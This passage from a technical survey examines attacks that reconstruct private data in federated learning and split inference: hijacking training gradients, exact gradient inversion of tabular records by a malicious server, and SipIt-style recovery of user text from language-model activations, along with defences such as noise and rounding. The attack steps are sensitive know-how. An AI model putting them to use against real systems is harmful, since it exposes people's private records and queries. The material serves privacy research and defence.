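Their reconstruction tests don't show whether binary features are safe. They removed the categorical features from both tables because this improved the models, and they attacked only images. The attacker knew the passive party's network and searched for an image that would produce a given code. With codes of 4, 8 or 16 bits, the resulting images were unrecognisable after 3,000 rounds of adjustment for each class of MNIST digits. Many different images share a code, so one would expect this even if the codes revealed something important. For binary features, it would be better to check how well each bit of the code agrees with each private column.

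### Training a decoder

If the passive party keeps a nonlinear layer, the exhaustive search no longer works, but an attacker can train a neural network, called a decoder, to turn activations back into inputs. Training the decoder requires examples of inputs paired with their activations, and the active party has only the activations.

Semenov and colleagues tested a method that solves this problem by interfering with training. The Feature-space Hijacking Attack, by Dario Pasquini and colleagues, requires a malicious active party with public data similar to the private data. It works in three steps:

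1. The attacker trains an encoder and a decoder on the public data, so that the decoder can reconstruct an input from the encoder's output.
2. It trains a third network, the discriminator, to distinguish the encoder's outputs from the passive party's activations. Instead of the true gradients, it sends the passive party gradients that make its activations harder to distinguish from the encoder's outputs.
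3. Once the two kinds of output look alike, it applies its decoder to the passive party's activations.

The attack reconstructed the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images when the passive party had a convolutional network, but failed when that party had dense layers, producing only a few kinds of image whatever the original was. The encoder and decoder worked equally well in both cases, so the attack failed at the second step, where the attacker couldn't make the dense network match the encoder.

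Some evidence also suggests that deeper cuts help protect the inputs. Semenov and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of UnSplit, the attack that fits both weights and inputs. It reconstructed images well when the passive party had one layer, but much less well with deeper cuts.

All of these tests used images, where a decoder can exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels. A table has no such structure, but a decoder for a binary feature only has to choose between two values, and a few customers whose marital status the retailer already knows could serve as training examples. None of the experiments here measured how well a decoder recovers binary columns from activations after a nonlinear layer, so it is unclear how much protection a deeper cut gives tabular data.

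### Exact recovery from gradients

In horizontal federated learning, attackers have recovered entire tabular records, including continuous features. In this setting, a server sends the same model to every participant, and each participant sends back gradients computed from its own records. The server has all the weights, and a malicious server can set them.

A first-layer neuron may output zero unless its weighted sum plus a constant, the bias, is positive. Only records that activate such a neuron affect its gradients. The gradient for its weights is the sum of these records, each multiplied by a coefficient, and the gradient for its bias is the sum of the same coefficients. If just one record activates the neuron, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives that record exactly.

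For example, suppose two records are (1, 0.2) and (0, 0.5), with coefficients 0.3 and −0.1. Only the first record activates neuron A, whose gradients are (0.3, 0.06) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the first record, (1, 0.2). Both records activate neuron B, whose gradients are (0.3, 0.01) and 0.2. The same division gives (1.5, 0.05), which is neither record. But subtracting A's gradients from B's leaves (0, −0.05) and −0.1, and dividing these gives the second record, (0, 0.5).

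*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns this subtraction into a systematic attack. The server gives all first-layer neurons the same weights but different biases, so that each neuron activates at a different threshold of the same weighted sum. It also sets the later layers so that the coefficients match across neurons. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons then isolates the records whose weighted sums fall between the two thresholds. If several records fall in that range, the server adds thresholds within it in the next round.

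The hard part is knowing when only one record is left, because a mixture of two people's incomes and ages looks as plausible as a real person, whereas a mixture of two photographs is easy to recognise. Diana and colleagues solved this with a test based on spans. In each round, the server draws new random weights for the last layer, which changes the coefficients. If the new thresholds have separated all the records in an interval, the previous round's sum for that interval must lie in the span of the new results. If two records are still together, their coefficients have almost certainly changed by different factors, so the old sum lies outside that span. The proof assumes that the records in the interval are linearly independent.

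Diana and colleagues tested the attack on 2,048 people from Californian census data, using a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. It recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds, with no spurious ones, and needed one more round to verify them. The best earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even when given the smallest distance between two people's weighted sums, which a real attacker wouldn't know. After four rounds, the earlier attack had found nearly 1,000 real records and about 430 spurious ones, and the attacker couldn't tell which were which. On a data set of house sales, where the records lie closer together, the new attack also recovered every record in 11 rounds. With a badly chosen distance, the earlier attack never found more than 1,000.

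Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, needed only one round. Their attack finds a record that is alone at some neuron, calculates its contribution to all the other gradients and subtracts it. This can leave another record alone at a different neuron, and the attack then repeats the process. They tested it on tabular data with 561 smartphone sensor measurements per record. An honest server with a randomly initialised network recovered every record in a batch of 64, but only 47.5% of a batch of 128 and 11.5% of a batch of 256. A malicious server that had similar data and adjusted the biases recovered all records in batches of up to 512.

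These attacks don't contradict the proof that activations cannot reveal arbitrary real-valued features, because that proof assumes the passive party's weights are secret. In vertical federated learning, the passive party keeps its weights and their gradients private, so the retailer has no weight gradients to divide. A protocol that let the active party choose the passive party's first layer or see its weight gradients would lose this protection.

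The attack by Diana and colleagues would also reveal less on tables with only binary features. Eight binary features allow at most 256 different records, so many of the 25,000 patients in Monkey-pox must have identical records. The division would still give their features correctly, but no threshold can separate identical records, so the server couldn't work out which diagnosis belongs to which patient.

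### From public data to deployed systems

All the experiments in these papers simulate the parties on public data because, according to Qiu and colleagues, companies that use vertical federated learning treat their data sets as proprietary. None of the papers reports recovering a feature from a deployed system.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that real systems are safe. There may be few systems to attack, since Wu and colleagues found very few deployments. A successful attack would also be hard to notice. The retailer follows the protocol and searches on its own computers, so the social network would see nothing unusual. The retailer would have no reason to publish the result.

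## Experiments on recovering text from language-model activations

Text is another private input with finitely many possible values. A language model reads it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each position in a text holds exactly one token, so a one-hot vector of length 50,257 can represent that position. A text of 20 tokens is a record with about a million binary features, of which exactly 20 are 1.

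A phone might run the first layers of a language model on its owner's question and send the activations to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The server's operator often has the weights of the first layers, because the operator supplied the model or because anyone can download the model. Recovering the question from the activations is then a nonlinear problem with known weights.

At each layer, the model computes a separate list of activations for each position, with 768 numbers per list in the smallest GPT-2. The first step is linear and multiplies a token's one-hot vector by the weights to select its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Later layers apply nonlinear functions and use a mechanism called attention to mix information between positions.

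### Why two texts almost never collide

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts almost surely produce different activations at the last position, which depends on the whole text. Their theorem assumes that

- the vocabulary and the maximum length of a text are finite,
- the network's functions are analytic, meaning that near every point they equal a convergent power series,
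- the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, and
- training consists of finitely many gradient descent steps with learning rates between 0 and 1.

The proof extends the collision argument for linear maps. For any two different texts, the squared distance between their activations is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. A single choice of weights that gives the two texts different activations rules out the first case. If the texts differ in their last token, one can switch off the later layers and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they differ only earlier, one can set the attention so that the last position copies the token from the first place where they differ. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so the set of weights that cause any collision also has no volume.

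Training is very unlikely to move the weights into this set. A gradient step is an analytic map, and Nikolaou and colleagues showed that it almost never maps a region with positive volume to one with zero volume, so the trained weights still have a continuous distribution.

The theorem can fail for functions that aren't analytic, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. If a neuron has only negative weights, that function outputs 0 for every binary record. The same happens for all nearby weights, so the weights that cause these collisions occupy a nonzero volume. Most current language models use smooth functions that meet the theorem's assumption.

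The assumption about training is less realistic. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to the Adam optimiser, but not to clipped gradients or low-precision updates, both common in practice. The theorem therefore applies to an idealised model whose weights are exact real numbers.

### Billions of pairs without a collision

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, other collections and Python code, and compared the last-position activations of all 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The table gives the smallest distances for four of the models. They also tested several sizes of GPT-2 and of Google's Gemma 3.

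| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Randomly chosen texts are unlikely to include the hardest cases, so a second test started from the ten texts whose activations were closest to another text's. Nikolaou and colleagues extended each text with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and compared the resulting activations, again without finding a collision. They report more than 343 billion comparisons per model. That number is consistent with Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens if each comparison is between two continuations of the same text, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary would give only about 13 billion.

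Even so, some texts must produce identical last-position activations on a real computer. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per position, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry 17 bits. By the finite-precision bound, the last position can't have different activations for every text once texts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, and the model accepts texts of up to 128,000. Nearly all texts of this length are gibberish, so these collisions may never matter for real ones. The bound also doesn't limit an observer who sees every position, since each token adds another 4,096 activations.

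### Recovering one token at a time

Even when only one text fits, the observer still needs a way to find it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible texts of 20 tokens.

SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this search by using the order of the tokens. In models that generate text from left to right, the activations at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it. The observer tries tokens in the first position until the model reproduces the first set of activations, then keeps that token and moves on to the second position. This takes at most 20 × 50,000, or one million, trials.

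For example, suppose there are only three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with embeddings 1, 2 and 4. The first activation is the first token's embedding, and the second activation is the second token's embedding plus half the first's. If the observer sees 2 and 5, the first token must be "no". The second activation would then be 2 for "yes", 3 for "no" and 5 for "maybe", so the text is "no maybe". The observer needs at most six trials, three for each position, although there are nine possible texts.

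If the first activation also depended on the second token, the observer would have to guess both tokens together. SipIt does not work on language models whose activations depend on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

SipIt needs the activations at every position, but they can come from any layer. It uses gradients to choose which token to try next, so that it needs fewer trials. On 100 texts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2's activations in an average of 28 seconds per text. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token but took 65 minutes per text. On Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SipIt recovered all 50 texts of ten tokens and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. The theorem guarantees only the upper limit of one million trials, so the faster search is an experimental result.

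### When gradient descent misses the answer

Other gradient-based searches fail more often, even though the answer is just as unique. SipIt tests an actual token after every gradient step. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, instead let a vector move freely among the embeddings until the model's activations nearly matched the observed ones. Only then did they test the tokens whose embeddings were nearest to the vector. They ran this on GPT-2 with ten-token texts from web pages:

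| Setting | Maximum gradient steps per token | Maximum tokens tested | Texts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

On Wikipedia sentences, the fast setting recovered only 10% of the texts. SipIt recovered all 100 web texts used for a direct comparison, taking 0.65 seconds per token.

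Checking an answer was easy throughout. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered tokens through the model, the total squared error was around 10⁻¹¹ for correct texts and about ten orders of magnitude larger for incorrect ones. An attacker can therefore tell whether it has succeeded without knowing the original text. The search sometimes failed because the vector settled near the wrong token. The high-accuracy setting corrected most of these errors, but partly by brute force, since 10,000 tokens are a fifth of the vocabulary.

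Słowikowski and Majewski found that most of the errors were on common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. They attribute this to the embeddings of common words lying close together, and suggest that rare tokens, such as those in random passwords, may be easier to recover. Their explanation is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it. Of the 542 wrong tokens, 417 started a new word, but so do most tokens in English text. Common words would also account for the most errors if every token were equally likely to fail. The roughly 150 failed texts had more than three errors each on average, so earlier errors probably caused many of the later ones.

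One can also adjust the vectors for all positions at once. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, did this with shortened prompts on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Their method scored 99.65% on the average of two measures of token accuracy and took 47 seconds per prompt, while SipIt scored 99.69% and took about five minutes. They argue that their method inherits the guarantee of exact recovery from the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, but that theorem only establishes that two different sequences of tokens won't give the same activations. The search runs over arbitrary vectors, some of which could match the activations without being close to the right tokens.

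### Seeing only some of the activations

The theorem implies that the activations at the last position alone uniquely determine the text, but nobody has an efficient exact method for recovering the text from them. Nikolaou and colleagues left this problem to future work.

In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained neural networks to turn GPT-2's activations back into text. A network given the activations at all 32 positions recovered 94% of the texts exactly. A similar network given only the last position recovered none exactly and got 7.8% of the tokens right. The activations at the last position almost certainly identify the text, so this failure reflects the network's limits rather than missing information. Someone with a short list of possible texts could run each one through GPT-2 and compare its activations with the observed ones.

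Removing part of every position's activations only partly protects the text. When Fan and Wang set the 70% of activations closest to zero to exactly zero, the share of correct tokens in questions reconstructed from the small model Qwen3-0.6B fell from 99.8% to 69.6%, which they describe as a modest decrease. A reader could still work out the subject of many questions. Taking the activations from deeper in the model improved protection somewhat. With half the activations set to zero, the share of correct tokens was 99.8% after two blocks of layers and 77.7% after seven.

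In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) compressed each position's 768 activations in GPT-2 to between 64 and 256 numbers. An attacker who knew the compression method still recovered an average of 19% to 69% of the tokens, depending on the depth of the cut.

### Rounding the activations

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still recovers the exact text from activations with small errors, as long as the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens there. Von Strauss showed that half is the exact limit for keeping a set of texts distinct. If two texts have activations a distance m apart, moving each by m/2 can make them coincide.

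This gives a condition for safe rounding. Rounding k activations to multiples of a step δ changes each one by at most δ/2, so the whole list moves by at most √k · δ/2. If m is the smallest distance between any two texts, rounding therefore can't cause a collision as long as

δ < m/√k.

For Llama 3.1 8B, where k is 4,096, the step has to be smaller than m/64.

von Strauss tested rounding on a sample of 100,000 film reviews and web texts, looking only at the last position. There were no collisions with the original 16-bit activations or after rounding to 8 bits. With 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of texts collided in Llama 3.1 8B, mostly in the deeper layers.

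These collisions come from the way the activations were rounded. The largest activation in a layer set the step size for the whole layer, so a few very large values could make the rounding too coarse for all the others. There were enough bits to distinguish the texts, since 4,096 activations at 4 bits each have 16,384 bits and numbering 100,000 texts takes only 17. A better rounding scheme might avoid the collisions. Even without one, an observer with the activations at every position might be able to tell the colliding texts apart.

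Rounding the weights, by contrast, produces a slightly different network that still computes precise activations. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in three models after rounding their weights to 4 or 8 bits. The smallest distance between activations in the last layer grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5. So compressing a model this way to fit on a phone does not protect the owner's text from being recovered from the activations.

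### Noise that hides the text also harms the model

Fan and Wang added random noise to the activations. At a noise level of 0.1, SipIt's accuracy on Qwen3-8B fell from 99.7% to 90.6%. On Qwen3-0.6B, their own attack still got 94.5% of tokens right at that level, but only 3.6% at a level of 1, where the noise also ruined the model's output. In one example, the model answered a question about why some people enjoy horror films by discussing an investment. On Falcon3-1B, 78.7% of the recovered tokens were still correct at a level of 1, so the noise needed to prevent recovery differs between models.

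Bell tested 1,536 combinations of model, layer, and type and strength of normally distributed noise, looking for one that was both moderately useful and moderately private. A combination counted as moderately useful if the model's most likely next token stayed the same at least half the time. It counted as moderately private if no attack picked the correct text from about 50,000 candidates more than half the time. No combination met both criteria.

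The type of noise made a large difference to Bell's decoder for all 32 positions:

| Noise | Texts recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal in all activations | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Larger in activations that affect the prediction less | 0% | 1.1% |

Exact recovery is a poor measure of privacy here too, because an attacker who gets 95.3% of the tokens right will usually make at least one mistake in 32 tokens. The comparison with the third row isn't quite fair, although that row looks much better for the user. Both types of noise had a nominal strength of 5, but the second type divides the variance by each activation's influence on the prediction, so the total noise can be very different.

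Bell also designed a new kind of model that did reach the region between these extremes. It computes its predictions from a small part of the activations, which leaves the rest free for noise. But versions with about 90 million parameters gave the correct next token, on average, only a fifth to a sixth of the probability that an ordinary model of the same size did.

### Text and tables when the weights are secret

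SipIt and the gradient searches have to run the first layers on their guesses, so the observer needs the weights. Approximate weights may be enough. In the experiments by Politis and Pappas, the client trained GPT-2 further on its own texts, and the attacker had only the public version. The attacker used a form of SipIt that limits the number of trials per token, so exact recovery is no longer guaranteed. It recovered 95.3% of the tokens, compared with 98.1% with the client's actual weights. However, the client trained on only 128 short passages, so its weights may have changed very little.

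An observer without the weights can train a decoder if it has activations paired with the correct tokens. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple decoder recovered about 59% of tokens when the user's device ran two layers. That is a high rate for a decoder trained on fewer than 900 examples, but the test set had only 221 examples, and the results varied by about ten percentage points between runs.

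A retailer that receives activations from a social network usually has neither the weights nor such examples. The theorem about language models doesn't help, because it shows only that different inputs give different activations when the weights are the same. If the weights are secret, the retailer can't distinguish a text from a version with two tokens, such as "yes" and "no", swapped throughout, since swapping their embeddings as well gives the same activations.

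SipIt also loses its main advantage on tables, because the features in a dense layer have no causal order and the observer can't confirm one before guessing the others. With 100 binary features, an observer with the weights would need at most 200 trials if the features entered a causal network one at a time, but trying every record in a dense network could take about 10³⁰ trials.

The theorem's proof suggests that the active party can tell which patients have identical records, though not what the records contain, even when the weights are secret and the passive party keeps several layers. If those layers use analytic functions, different binary records almost surely give different activations, apart from rounding. In the Monkey-pox data, 25,000 patients share at most 256 different records, so a group of patients with identical records would contain about 100 or more on average. If the active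 party learned one patient's record from another source, it would know the records of everyone in that patient's group.
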